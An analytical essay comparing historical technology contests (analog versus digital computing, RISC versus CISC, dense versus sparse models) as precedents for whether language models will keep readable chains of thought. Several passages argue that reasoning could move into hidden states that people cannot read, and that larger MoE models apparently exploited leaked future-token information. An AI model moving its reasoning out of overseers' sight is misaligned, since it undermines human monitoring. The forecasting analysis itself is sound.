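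Each added bit quadruples the resources that analog computation needs, so going from 8 bits to 12 multiplies them by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. The resources needed for digital addition grow in proportion to the number of bits, so they rise by a factor of 12/8 = 1.5. Those needed for digital multiplication grow roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they rise by a factor of about 2.25.

Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, estimates that analog computing can be more efficient than digital typically below about 8 bits of precision. If the two use the same energy at 8 bits, then at 12 bits analog addition uses about 170 times as much energy as digital, and analog multiplication about 114 times as much. By the same calculation, analog addition at 4 bits would use 1/128 as much energy as digital. Real savings are far smaller, because thermal noise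 no longer determines most of analog's energy use at such low precision, and the energy used for other purposes does not shrink as fast.

Cressman and Sarpeshkar (2026) report in *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* that going from 8-bit to 16-bit addition multiplies the power needed by about 65,000 in an analog system limited by thermal noise, but only doubles it in a digital one. When they plot power against signal-to-noise ratio, the two curves cross, and analog uses less power below the crossing point. Feedback and calibration can move that point in analog's favour, but 1/f noise, a slower kind of fluctuation, also limits the precision that a circuit of a given area can reach.

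This derivation fits modern chips better than the machines of the 1950s, whose main problem was inaccurate parts. According to Rubin, resistors and capacitors accurate to 0.01% arrived in the second half of that decade. These better components improved accuracy a hundredfold, or by between six and seven bits. Thermal noise was only part of the reason von Neumann's contrast was right for the machines he knew.

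A machine can also combine the two methods. Cressman and Sarpeshkar use the example of detecting when a count of pulses reaches 4,096, or 2¹². A digital circuit can do this with twelve one-bit units. An analog circuit can add a little charge to one capacitor with every pulse, but it must then distinguish 4,096 levels. A combined circuit can use three capacitors with 16 levels (4 bits) each. When the first fills up, it resets and sends a pulse to the second, which sends pulses to the third in the same way. Under the thermal-noise rule, a 12-bit capacitor needs 4⁸, or about 65,000, times the energy of a 4-bit one, so the three small capacitors together need about 1/22,000 of the energy of the large one.

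Sarpeshkar concluded in *Analog Versus Digital* (1998) that the most efficient computer would combine analog and digital computation and spread information over many wires, each with moderate precision. A transformer that writes out its steps has a loosely similar structure, with graded hidden states inside each pass and a discrete token between passes.

### Discreteness as error correction

Digital circuits also stop errors from spreading. Suppose 1 volt stands for the digit 1 and 0 volts for the digit 0. If noise reduces a 1 to 0.9 volts, the next stage still treats it as a 1 and sends out a full volt. An analog stage cannot distinguish a damaged 1 from a correct 0.9, so it passes the error on. After 100 analog stages that each add an independent random error of 1%, the typical total error is 10%. In the digital chain, the error remains zero unless a single disturbance pushes a voltage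 past the halfway mark.

This is especially valuable in long calculations. Von Neumann estimated that a job worth giving to a fast computer involved about a million multiplications of ten-digit numbers, or a billion elementary steps. In radar or television, a mistake in one of billions of steps hardly affects the result, but he thought that in nearly 30% of a computing machine's steps, a single mistake could ruin the whole answer.

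Restoring the signal doesn't correct a component that outputs a clean 1 instead of a 0. In 1956 von Neumann showed how to reduce such errors by duplicating unreliable components and combining their outputs. Adding copies makes an error less likely but generally can't rule it out.

In theory, a noiseless analog network could store unlimited information in the endless digits of a single number. In the 1990s, Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that any reasonable kind of analog noise, however small, reduces such a network to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of distinct states. A finite automaton can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but it can't check whether a string of any length has as many closing brackets as opening ones, because it would need a new state for every possible count.

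They also proved that an analog network can do any task of this restricted kind with perfect reliability if the noise always stays below a small enough bound. But the most common model of noise, the bell curve, has no bound. In *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, Maass and Sontag found that with such noise a network fails at many tasks that even a finite automaton can do.

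These theorems show that continuous quantities give a computer no extra power once there is noise. They don't show that digital computers are more powerful than analog ones, because a real digital computer with a fixed memory is also a finite automaton. They came long after the commercial contest was over, so nobody could have used them to forecast it. Researchers have to test language models to find out whether errors build up in a similar way when the models reason in hidden states.

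### Thirty years of displacement

After ENIAC, many engineers borrowed from both analog and digital computers rather than simply replacing one with the other. In 1950 a group from the aircraft industry demonstrated MADDIDA, a computer with digital components organised like a differential analyzer. Its users could connect 42 digital integrators much as they would have connected analog ones. By 1956, according to *Not Only Digital* in Communications of the ACM, researchers were proposing to simulate the analog computer entirely in digital software.

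Others combined the two kinds of machine. In 1952 George Philbrick, who made analog computers, used the word "hybrid" for finding a rough answer on an analog machine and then a more accurate one on a digital machine. In the hybrids of the 1960s, both halves worked on the same problem at once. Rubin describes systems in which converters turned voltages into digits and back, while separate lines carried control signals. Some manufacturers also built digital logic into their analog computers. The first conference on such systems took place in 1960.

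By then manufacturers were already leaving the market. Boeing and Goodyear stopped making analog computers in the late 1950s or soon after, and Reeves, one of the original manufacturers, followed in the early 1960s. But new companies also entered, and the largest analog machines kept growing. A model computer science curriculum from 1968 still included a course on analog and hybrid computing. Bissell puts the end of general use in the mid-1970s, while Small finds significant applications well into the late 1970s. One machine, the Anacom, was still running in 1991. Counting from ENIAC, digital computers took about thirty years to displace analog ones.

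This timing depended on speed and cost. Von Neumann's precision argument can't explain it, because digital machines were already more precise in 1948. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Analog Computing?* mainly credits the transistor and the later shrinking of circuits, and Columbia Engineering's *The Unbelievable Zombie Comeback of Analog Computing* says that integrated circuits made digital processing cheaper, more reliable and more versatile. To close Project Cyclone's gap of 3,600 to 7,800 times, digital speed had to double 12 or 13 times. At one doubling every two years from about 1950, that would have taken until the mid-1970s. The estimate is rough, because digital progress was uneven and analog machines also improved, but it gives the right decade.

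Small's *The Analogue Alternative* puts more weight on non-technical causes, particularly the role of the military and the working practices of analog engineers. These may well explain why some groups kept their machines longer than others, but they seem less able to explain why nearly every industry gave up analog within two decades. Bissell doesn't think there was any single cause, but mentions that digital machines became easier to use and that business customers gave them a much larger market. An analog computer was of little use for running a payroll, and payrolls and similar work helped pay for the digital hardware that engineers later adopted.

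### Insight and checking

Users of analog computers valued being able to see and handle their problem. In a 1940 memo, Philbrick wrote that anyone who could follow a flow diagram could demonstrate how an industrial process behaved, "with no more effort than is needed to turn knobs". Engineers often said the machines gave them a "feel" for a design. *From analogy-making to modelling* describes analog computing as a way of modelling and generating information, which helps explain why users accepted inexact numbers.

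But even here, making a circuit more efficient could make its computation harder to see. Bissell explains that a skilled operator used feedback loops to save amplifiers, but lost direct access to some intermediate quantities. In the spring circuit, an engineer can read the displacement and velocity (with its sign reversed) directly, but the acceleration exists only as a sum at the input of the first amplifier, so displaying it would take an extra amplifier.

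Analog computers were also harder to check. Rubin admits that he would tune his equipment until it reproduced an earlier solution, and sometimes "de-tuned" it to get the answer he expected. He thought the demand for more accurate components came partly from analysts who wanted to show their managers the same result twice, even when the model was inexact. Henry Babbage had listed repeatability among the advantages of digital machines, and Project Cyclone used digital computers to check analog results. So although an analog machine made it easier to understand how a system behaved, its answers were harder to confirm than a digital machine's.

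Much of the insight engineers got from analog computers did not depend on analog hardware, and they eventually regained it on digital machines. In Simulink, a widely used simulation program, they connect blocks on a screen much as earlier engineers connected amplifiers, and they can display the signals between the blocks.

### Analog chips for neural networks

Neural networks have revived interest in analog computing because they tolerate imprecise arithmetic. Murmann reports that a trained network can often run with numbers of 4 bits or fewer, well within the range where analog can be more efficient. Training tends to need at least 8 bits, so a company might run its models on analog chips but would probably still need digital ones to train them.

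An analog chip can store each of a neural network's weights as the conductance of a circuit element. When the chip applies an input voltage to an element, the current through it equals the voltage times the conductance, which multiplies the input by the weight. The currents from many elements flow into one wire, where they add together. A converter then turns the total into digits.

Arithmetic accounts for only part of the energy used, however. Murmann gives 75 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule) for a 16-bit digital multiplication and addition on an older generation of chips, but about 1,000 for reading one byte from a small memory. With local memory included, good digital designs used 150 to 200 femtojoules for each 8-bit operation, so even arithmetic that used no energy would save at most about half. The better argument for analog is that weights can stay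 where the calculation happens, which avoids much of the traffic to and from memory, though digital designers can use similar layouts. For networks with one-bit weights, experimental analog chips needed about 4 femtojoules per operation or less, and digital versions came close. Murmann considers 4-bit networks more promising.

In *Analog Computing*, an undated article on a personal website, Pedersen says an IBM analog chip performs 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with about 1 trillion for similar digital systems. But he also says analog AI chips have an effective precision of only 3 to 4 bits, so part of the gain may come from less exact calculation. A team at the University of Southern California has developed a circuit that lets imprecise analog devices perform high-precision tasks. J. Joshua Yang, who led the work, told USC Viterbi that it was orders of magnitude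 more efficient than digital at similar precision. If that advantage holds for a complete system with memory and converters, it would weaken the main objection to analog.

Analog computing has not yet changed the market. Leading language models in 2025 and 2026 still ran on digital chips. In *Analog Computers, Part 1*, a survey for an electronics magazine, Maddison (2026) says only that people will "possibly" use analog computers extensively again.

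### Scoring the arguments

The table scores the main arguments on direction, date, form and reason, taking general-purpose scientific computing by 1980 as the market.

| Argument | Direction | Date | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage: reliable digital machines will replace most integrators | Right | None given | Right | Partly right; cheap electronics also mattered |
| Shaw: there is wide scope for both | Wrong by 1980 | None given | Wrong | Right about gearwheels, not about electronics |
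| Mauchly and Eckert: one flexible machine can replace many special ones | Right | Decades too early | Right | Well supported |
| Von Neumann: digits make precision cheap | Right | None given | Right | Explains the advantage but not the timing |
| Analog users: analog is faster and cheaper | Wrong | None given | Wrong | True at first, until digital machines caught up |
| Analog users: rough answers are good enough | Wrong | None given | Wrong | Often true, but customers also wanted repeatable answers |
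| Analog users: analog gives more insight | Wrong | None given | Partly right; digital software copied the layout | A real benefit that did not need analog hardware |

Some of these scores are generous. Von Neumann explained why digital machines mattered but did not forecast their market share, so his score reflects the direction his argument implied. Mauchly and Eckert lose on date because they presented ENIAC as already able to make analog experiments unnecessary, but engineers kept buying analog computers for another two decades. The digital side's score of "right" on form also depends on judging the outcome in 1980. A referee in the mid-1960s would have had good reason to expect hybrid computers to win for simulating missiles and aircraft.

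The argument from speed was backed by the best measurements but led to the wrong forecast. A forecaster in 1950 could have seen that digital machines were thousands of times too slow for missile simulation, but would also have needed to know how fast that gap was closing. The precision argument held up better because it compared how costs grow as well as their level at the time. However, it depended on users needing many digits, which they often don't when running neural networks.

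## RISC against CISC processors

By the time digital computers had displaced analog ones, their designers were arguing about how much work a single instruction should do. A complex instruction set computer (CISC) has some instructions that carry out several steps each. A reduced instruction set computer (RISC) has only simple instructions, which programs combine to do anything more elaborate. RISC chips were clearly faster in the 1980s, and some experts expected them to replace Intel's x86 line, the CISC processors in most PCs. Intel responded by copying much of what made RISC fast while keeping the x86 instruction set, and x86 remained dominant in PCs while RISC became dominant in phones.

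### One addition written both ways

A processor's instruction set is the list of operations it can perform and the bit pattern that encodes each one. Software companies usually sell programs as sequences of these patterns, called machine code, which a processor with a different instruction set can't run directly. Assembly language replaces the bit patterns with short names so that people can read and write the instructions.

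Suppose a program keeps a running total in memory and needs to add to it a number held in a register, one of the few storage slots inside the processor. An x86 program can do this with one instruction, ADD [total], EAX, where EAX is the register and the brackets mark a place in memory. RISC arithmetic works only on registers, so a RISC program needs three instructions. LOAD R2, [total] copies the old total into a second register, ADD R2, R2, R1 adds the number in R1, and STORE R2, [total] puts the result back in memory.

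The steps are the same either way, but a CISC processor has to derive them from the single instruction. Designers mostly handled this with microcode, a small program stored inside the processor, and the microcode kept growing. *The Case for the Reduced Instruction Set Computer* (Patterson and Ditzel, 1980) gives the figures for two machines from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The PDP-11/40 had 256 words of microcode of 56 bits each. Its successor, the VAX-11/780, had 5,120 words of 96 bits each, or 34 times as many bits in total.

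### The argument in 1980

The time a processor takes to run a program is

time = number of instructions × cycles per instruction × cycle time,

where a cycle is one tick of the processor's clock. Complex instructions reduce the first factor. RISC designers let it grow in the hope of shrinking the other two. If a RISC program has 50% more instructions but each takes half as many cycles, it finishes in 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the time at the same clock speed.

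Patterson and Ditzel argued that complex instructions reduced the first factor less than designers thought. Compilers, which translate languages such as C or Fortran into machine instructions, were taking over from assembly programmers and often had no use for the complex instructions. In measurements of one IBM compiler, 10 instructions accounted for 80% of all instructions executed, and 30 for 99%. One business program used only 84 of the IBM 370's 183 instructions, and 48 of those accounted for more than 99% of the instructions it executed.

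Adding an instruction could also slow down the others, because more complicated control circuits tend to need a longer cycle. Patterson and Ditzel argued that if leaving out an instruction speeds up the cycle by 10%, that instruction has to speed up the machine by more than 10% to be worth having. Some instructions were also slower than a series of simpler ones doing the same job. The VAX's INDEX instruction, for example, finds the address of an item in a list and checks that the item's number is within range. Patterson and Ditzel did this 45% faster with a handful of simple instructions.

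Patterson and Ditzel also considered design time, which the equation leaves out. DEC had designed and begun delivering its first computer in six months, but a machine like the VAX took at least three years, and DEC had already issued more than 50 patches for the VAX's microcode. If chip density doubled every two years, a team that needed two years to design a processor could start two years later than a team that needed four, finish on the same day, and use chips twice as dense. RISC designers could also use the space they saved for other features that increased speed, such as caches (small, fast memories on the chip). Patterson and Ditzel therefore expected RISC to "always stay one step ahead".

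Two DEC engineers, Douglas Clark and William Strecker, replied the same year. They objected mainly that no real hardware supported these claims, according to The Chip Letter's *RISC on a Chip*. The equation shows why this objection was fair. A compiler could show how many instructions a RISC program would need, but measuring the cycles per instruction and the cycle time required a working machine. Patterson and Ditzel's best example was the 801, an experimental IBM machine that ran some programs about five times as fast as one of the company's mainframes, and they admitted that many details were lacking.

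The INDEX result had another weakness, since DEC might have built that one instruction badly and could improve it in the next model. Patterson and Ditzel answered that a compiler chooses among instructions partly by their relative speeds, so if those speeds changed between models, DEC would need a different compiler for each model to get the best code.

### What the hardware showed

Patterson's group at Berkeley received its first working chips, RISC-I, in May 1982. Some instructions ran up to five times slower than planned, which the group blamed on manufacturing. The second design, RISC-II, did not have this problem. It had about 41,000 transistors on one chip and was comfortably faster than both the VAX-11/780, an expensive minicomputer, and Motorola's 68000, which The Chip Letter calls the most advanced microprocessor of its day.

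A result like this still mixes the effect of the instruction set with the effects of other differences between the machines. In 1991 Clark and another DEC engineer, Dileep Bhandarkar, tried to separate them. They ran nine standard test programs on DEC's VAX 8700 and the MIPS M/2000, a RISC machine with similar internal organisation and clock speed. On average the MIPS machine executed 2.17 times as many instructions, but it needed only 1.7 cycles for each, while the VAX needed 9.9, a ratio of 5.77. Overall, the VAX therefore needed about 2.7 times as many cycles (5.77 / 2.17), ranging from just under 2 times as many on one program to almost 4 on another.

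The two machines used different compilers, so some of this advantage may have come from software. Even so, the result is strong evidence for the 1980 argument. It fits the pattern Patterson and Ditzel predicted, and it came from engineers at DEC, which made the VAX, including one who had co-written the sceptical reply. But DEC's customers had programs that ran only on a VAX, and some kept buying the machines until about 2000.

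### How x86 survived

Given these results, it was reasonable to expect RISC designs to replace x86, as they did the VAX. In January 1992 Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor who studied operating systems, criticised Linus Torvalds for writing Linux, then a new operating system, around an x86 chip. O'Reilly's *The Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate* (1999) reprints the exchange. Tanenbaum wrote that RISC chips would "gradually take over from the 80x86 line" and run old PC programs by interpreting x86 instructions in software. The next day he added that in five years everyone would be using a SPARCstation-5, a RISC workstation from Sun Microsystems.

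Randy Burns, who worked at Sun, replied that he would love to see this happen, but he also thought it worthwhile to have an operating system tuned for the most common kind of computer. Tanenbaum had put the number of PCs at 60 million. These machines were part of the x86 installed base, meaning the software, hardware, data and skills that work with a design and that people would have to replace if they left it.

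Intel couldn't drop its complex instructions without breaking software that used them. *RISC versus CISC Wars in the PrePC and PC Eras* (Patterson, 2013) describes how the company's newer chips get around this by translating common x86 instructions into simpler internal ones, called micro-operations, as a program runs. For ADD [total], EAX, such a chip produces roughly the load, add and store that a RISC compiler would have generated. The rest of the chip can then use techniques RISC designers had shown to work, such as starting several instructions in the same cycle.

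John Mashey, one of the designers at MIPS, saw some truth in describing earlier chips, such as Intel's 486, as RISC implementations of CISC instruction sets. But he warned in *John Mashey on RISC/CISC* that the description could confuse people, because fast computers had shared many of the techniques involved for years. For example, an IBM mainframe had a cache in about 1969. Intel was therefore using techniques that were already common, as well as borrowing from its rivals.

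Patterson calls the overhead of the translation a "CISC tax". Intel's chips needed extra circuits and longer pipelines (the series of stages each instruction passes through), and they still needed microcode for the most complex instructions. But Intel's factories were ahead of those its RISC competitors could use, and the tax shrank as chips gained transistors. At the rate Patterson and Ditzel had assumed, a chip in 1996 would hold 2⁸ = 256 times as many transistors as one in 1980. A translator that filled half of the earlier chip would take up about 0.2% of the later one. Real translators became more elaborate, so their share of the chip fell by less than this. Patterson and Ditzel had written that every transistor would be precious "for at least the next ten years", and their best argument weakened once that stopped being true.

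By 1995 the gap was much smaller. Bhandarkar compared Intel's Pentium Pro, which used translation, with DEC's Alpha 21164, one of the fastest RISC chips. *Power Struggles* (Blem, Menon and Sankaralingam, 2013) quotes his results: the Pentium Pro had 80% to 90% of the Alpha's performance in general, but less than half on programs full of floating-point arithmetic, which scientists and engineers use heavily. For most PC owners, who ran office software and games, a deficit of 10% to 20% was a poor reason to replace all their programs.

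The x86 instruction set therefore survived, although the hardware that ran it changed. Tanenbaum was right that x86 programs could run by translation on a simpler machine, but he expected customers to buy a different chip to do it. Intel instead built the translator into the x86 chips that customers already wanted.

Language models could change in a similar way. OpenAI's Astra, if it loops its layers as reported, works differently inside but still takes in and produces ordinary text. However, the x86 case is weaker evidence that readable reasoning will last than it may seem. Customers' software depends on the questions a model accepts and the answers it returns, and relatively little of it needs to read the chain of thought in between. A company could therefore replace the chain of thought with hidden states and keep the same interface for nearly all its customers.

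### Did the instruction set still matter?

Blem and colleagues tested whether CISC's disadvantage had shifted from speed to energy use. They measured two chips with Arm's RISC instruction set (the Cortex-A8 and A9) and two x86 chips (Intel's Atom and a desktop i7) on 26 workloads from phones, desktops and servers. They ran the same version of Linux on all four chips and compiled every program with the same family of compilers.

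Leaving out a few extreme cases, the i7 finished tasks 5.8 to 8.4 times as fast as the A9. But its clock ran 3.4 times as fast, and measured in cycles, the gap was only 1.7 to 2.5 times. The i7 can also start four instructions per cycle to the A9's two, and it predicts much more accurately which way a program will branch. On one test, it was wrong about twice per thousand instructions, compared with 59 times for the A9. An Arm designer could build a chip with both features.

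Measurements of the code gave more direct evidence. Arm and x86 programs executed similar numbers of instructions in most tests. The exceptions included a chemistry program called tonto, whose Arm version executed four times as many instructions because x86 has single instructions for functions such as sine and cosine. The x86 chips often produced fewer than 1.3 micro-operations per instruction, which suggests that the compiler was mainly choosing simple instructions. Blem and colleagues concluded that the choice between RISC and CISC was largely irrelevant to both speed and energy. *ISA Wars*, a 2015 follow-up, added MIPS chips and reached the same conclusion.

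Four chips are a small sample, and the researchers couldn't measure the power used by the translation circuits separately. They also left out the tiny controllers found in household devices, where a translator would take up a larger share of the chip. For ordinary computers, the findings fit the history well. The instruction set made a 2.7-fold difference in 1991 and perhaps a 10% to 25% difference on general programs in 1995. By 2013, its effect was too small to distinguish from the effects of other design differences.

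### Phones, PCs and servers

If the instruction set mattered so little, RISC must have won in phones for other reasons, and Patterson gives several in *RISC versus CISC Wars in the PostPC Eras*. Smartphones had new operating systems and got their programs from app stores, so customers had no old x86 software they needed to keep running. Arm, the British company whose RISC instruction set phones used, also licensed its processor designs, so a phone maker could combine one with other circuits on a single chip. Anyone who wanted an x86 chip of this kind had to get it from Intel or AMD.

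He also credits RISC with better energy use and smaller size, citing industry figures from 2010 in which Arm and MIPS designs were 40% to 50% better than x86 on energy use per megahertz. The chips in that comparison did have this advantage, but measurements by Blem and colleagues suggest that it came from designing for low power and had little to do with the instruction set. The missing installed base and the licences seem to explain RISC's success better. By Patterson's count, RISC chips for phones, PCs and similar devices outnumbered CISC chips by at least 10 to 1 in 2010.

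PCs have changed much more slowly. Mercury Research estimates, as reported by SendTech Times, that Arm processors made up 14.4% of the PC market in the first quarter of 2026, including Chromebooks and Macs. Apple, which controls both the computer and its operating system, began moving its Macs from Intel to Arm in 2020 and ran old programs by translating them in software, much as Tanenbaum had imagined. His forecast for the whole market is still wrong after more than 30 years.

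The size of x86's lead in servers depends on whether it is measured by revenue or by processors shipped. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), analysts at the market research firm IDC, put machines without x86 processors at 44.8% of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But Arm's share of server processors shipped was only 17.7% in the first quarter, according to another Mercury estimate in WhatPSU's *AMD Achieves Record Server CPU Market Share in Q1 2026*. AI servers account for most of the difference. A server full of graphics processors (GPUs) costs far more than an ordinary one, and IDC counts its whole price under the instruction set of its main processor, which is often an Arm chip. Servers with GPUs or other accelerators brought in about 71% of revenue in the first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45 percent of data center market revenue*.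 x86 revenue fell by 2.9% that quarter, which IDC attributed to short supply rather than weak demand. Shipments are therefore the better guide to which instruction set leads in ordinary server work, and by that measure x86 is still ahead.

None of these figures includes a separate share for RISC-V, a free instruction set that also began at Berkeley and has mostly been used in small controllers.

Large cloud companies can move away from x86 more easily than PC owners because they have the source code of their own programs and can recompile it. Arm says that Google has moved more than 30,000 applications, including Gmail and YouTube, and intends to move most of its more than 100,000. The job still takes years, but a modest saving on each server can justify it for a company that runs huge numbers of them.

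### Itanium

Intel itself once tried to move away from x86. In 1989 researchers at Hewlett-Packard (HP) decided that RISC was approaching a limit of one instruction per cycle, according to *History* (2009), a web page on Itanium's development. They proposed having the compiler decide in advance which instructions could run at the same time. The processor would follow the compiler's plan, without the complex circuits that other chips use to make such decisions. HP and Intel developed the idea into Itanium, a server processor that reached the market in 2001.

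Itanium's design extended an argument that had served RISC well. Compilers had proved good at building programs from simple instructions, so perhaps they could also schedule those instructions. But scheduling depends on information the compiler doesn't have. Fetching a number from memory may take a few cycles if it is in a cache and hundreds if it isn't, and this can change each time the program runs. A conventional processor can run later instructions that don't need the number while it waits, but Itanium's compiler had to choose the order before the program ran.

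IDC predicted in 2000 that sales of Itanium servers would reach $28 billion in 2004. It later counted $1.4 billion, or 5% of the forecast. *Verkoop Itanium-servers ver beneden peil* (2005), a report in the Dutch trade publication Computable, gives a total of $1.5 billion from 33,623 servers, 76% of them sold by HP. IDC repeatedly lowered its forecasts and pushed back their dates.

| Forecast made | Year forecast | Itanium server sales forecast |
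|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2004 | $28 billion |
| Before January 2004 | 2007 | $8.7 billion |
| January 2004 | 2007 | $7.5 billion |
| After the 2004 results | 2009 | $6.6 billion |

Even the last of these required sales to grow by about 36% a year for five years. Intel was more optimistic than IDC. In January 2004, its head of server processors still expected Itanium to outsell Xeon, Intel's x86 server line, according to The Register's *Intel and IDC at odds over Itanium's future* (2004).

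By then AMD was selling Opteron, an x86 chip that could run both existing 32-bit programs and 64-bit programs, which can use far more memory. Itanium could run the 32-bit programs only through a translation layer, which Intel expected to reach at best 50% to 70% of the chip's normal speed. IDC warned that x86-compatible chips would put increasing pressure on Itanium, and The Register reported that Opteron's sales had already passed Itanium's. Intel released its own 64-bit x86 chips later that year but kept shipping Itanium until 2021.

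The sales figures don't show how much of Itanium's failure came from compilers and how much from the installed base. Opteron had the advantage on both counts, since it ran old programs at full speed and scheduled instructions in hardware. A cleaner test would have been an Itanium that ran x86 programs well or an incompatible chip that scheduled instructions in hardware, but neither was competing for the same customers on equal terms.

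### When people stopped reading machine code

Complex instructions had once made programming in assembly language easier. A programmer could write a single INDEX instruction where a simpler machine needed several lines, and the code was closer to what the programmer meant. Some designers wanted to go further and make machine instructions more like languages such as Fortran. Harvey Cragon, who led the design of a Texas Instruments computer with special hardware for running loops, told a workshop in 1980 that the hardware's promised benefits had not appeared and that "generality is lost".

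Once compilers wrote most machine code, it mattered much less whether people found an instruction convenient than whether a compiler could use it well. In a 1990 newsgroup discussion, *Re: 801 and Berkeley RISC*, one compiler writer describes changing a compiler to use the new ways of addressing memory on Motorola's 68020 and finding that the resulting programs ran more slowly. The writer also explains why this was unlikely to change. Compilers avoided the complicated features because they were slow, so chip designers had little reason to speed them up.

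Patterson and Ditzel didn't think programmers would lose anything they needed. In their view, a computer supported high-level languages properly if people could write and debug entirely in those languages without having to look at the layers below. RISC machines could meet that standard as well as CISC machines could, and RISC machines largely did.

This precedent gives little reason to hope that companies will keep a layer readable simply because people used to read it. But programmers could safely stop reading machine code because they still had the source code it came from, in a language they understood. A chain of thought is not compiled from anything more readable, so if a model does the same reasoning in hidden states, people have no source to go back to.

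### Scoring the arguments

The table uses the 2005 desktop PC market for every argument except the one about Itanium, which concerned servers in 2004. Burns's remark counts as an early statement of the installed-base argument, although he was defending Linux and made no forecast about chips.

| Argument | Direction | Date | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterson and Ditzel: simple instructions make faster and cheaper chips | Wrong for PCs | Right about the next generation of chips; none given for PCs | Partly right; x86 chips used simple instructions internally | Right while transistors were scarce |
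| Clark and Strecker: no real hardware supports the case for RISC | No forecast | None given | No forecast | Fair in 1980, but later hardware answered it |
| CISC designers: richer instructions support high-level languages | Right for PCs | None given | Partly right; the instructions stayed but compilers used few of them | Wrong; old software kept them alive |
| Tanenbaum: RISC will take over and run x86 programs in software | Wrong | Wrong; he expected it by 1997 | Wrong; Intel did the translation in hardware | Right about speed, but Intel could copy it |
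| Burns: it pays to support the most common machine | Right | None given | Right | Well supported |
| Itanium's designers: compilers can schedule work better than hardware | Wrong | Wrong in IDC's version | Wrong | Probably wrong, but incompatibility also hurt sales |

The CISC designers were right that their instruction sets would survive in PCs, but their reasoning was wrong. It also implied that DEC's VAX would survive, because the VAX had some of the richest instructions, and the VAX did not.

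Patterson and Ditzel's score depends the most on which market is chosen. They were right about workstations within a decade, and they were right about the winner in phones, though largely for reasons they hadn't given. Their 1980 paper discussed compatibility as one of the pressures that made instruction sets grow. They described a "perceived need" for it and treated it as a burden on the designer, without considering that it might also keep customers from leaving.

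## Dense against sparse neural networks

RISC and CISC designers disagreed about how much work one instruction should do, and neural network designers have similarly disagreed about how much of a network each token should use. A dense network uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse one uses only some of them. Most sparse language models are mixtures of experts (MoE), which keep many alternative versions of certain layers and run only a few of them for each token. Dense designs were still a serious choice for the largest open models in 2024, but by late 2026 new open models of that size were sparse.

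This contest is a closer precedent for latent reasoning than the previous two because it concerned the same kind of model and companies switched mainly to get more from their computing budgets. They also had almost no installed base to protect, since a sparse model takes in and produces the same text as a dense one. The contest also prompted an unusually precise forecast, which proved a poor guide.

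### How a router chooses experts

The feed-forward step of each transformer layer, which processes every token separately, typically holds a large share of the parameters. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* describes how an MoE replaces this step with several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that picks among them.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two for each token. The router computes a score for each expert from the token's hidden state and turns the scores into probabilities, say 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. Only the first two experts run. The router rescales their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, so that they add up to 1, and uses these as weights. If the first expert outputs a 4 at some position in the hidden state and the second outputs an 8, the layer's output there is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. The selection of experts may differ for the next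 token and at the next layer.

The weights also let the router learn. Training works by making small adjustments, which are possible for a weight of 0.75 but not for a yes-or-no choice between experts.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, because an expert that receives more tokens gets more training, which makes the router more likely to choose it again. Designers therefore add a penalty for uneven use. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) multiply each expert's share of the tokens by the average probability the router assigns to it, then multiply the sum of these products by the number of experts. With four experts in equal use, the penalty is 4 × (4 × ¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert gets every token with probability 1, the penalty is 4.

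Chips also reserve a limited amount of memory for each expert's tokens. Clark and colleagues left room for twice the average number of tokens per expert. If 1,000 tokens arrive at four experts, the average is 250, so each expert has room for 500. When the router sends 600 tokens to the same expert, 100 of them don't fit and skip the step. Skipping it does little harm, because the step only adds to a token's hidden state, which otherwise carries on unchanged.

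### More parameters for the same arithmetic

In a dense network, every added parameter means more arithmetic for every token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) described layers of up to thousands of subnetworks, called experts, of which only a handful ran for each input. The network could therefore store much more of what it learned from its training text while doing about the same amount of arithmetic.

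Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a current sparse model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, meaning they are used for a given token. Each layer uses 8 of its 256 experts per token. The 774 billion idle parameters must belong to the 248 unused experts in each layer, which comes to about 3.1 billion per expert across all layers. The eight chosen experts therefore account for about 25 billion active parameters, and the other 17 billion, in attention and other shared parts, are used for every token. A dense model of the same total size would need about 19 times as much arithmetic per token.

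The extra parameters help considerably, but less than the same number would in a dense model. Clark and colleagues estimated that a model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts predicted text as well as a dense model with 370 million parameters. The gain varied by task. The equivalent dense model had 284 million parameters on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, and 535 million on The Pile, a varied collection of texts.

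### Memory, communication and instability

Sparsity saves arithmetic but not memory, because any of the experts may be needed for the next token. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters. Storing them at two bytes each takes 5.56 terabytes, or about 70 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes each, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A dense model the size of K3's active part, 104 billion parameters, would fit on three. A company that serves thousands of users at once can spread the cost of the chips over all of them, but someone running a model alone can't.

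The experts are also on different chips, so the chips have to send hidden states to each other. In DeepSeek-V3, the hidden state is a list of 7,168 numbers, and each sparse layer sends it to eight routed experts, according to the specifications in *LIMINAL* (2025). The model has 58 such layers. If every chosen expert is on another chip, the chips send 7,168 × 8 × 58 numbers out for each token and the same number back, or about 6.7 million in total. Clark and colleagues found this exchange generally more demanding than the communication needed to split up a dense layer. When they halved the number of experts per token, their models ran almost twice as fast.

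Clark and colleagues found that their larger models became unstable during training unless they shuffled the tokens before assigning them to experts. They suspected that the balancing step leaked information about later tokens and that larger models learned to exploit it.

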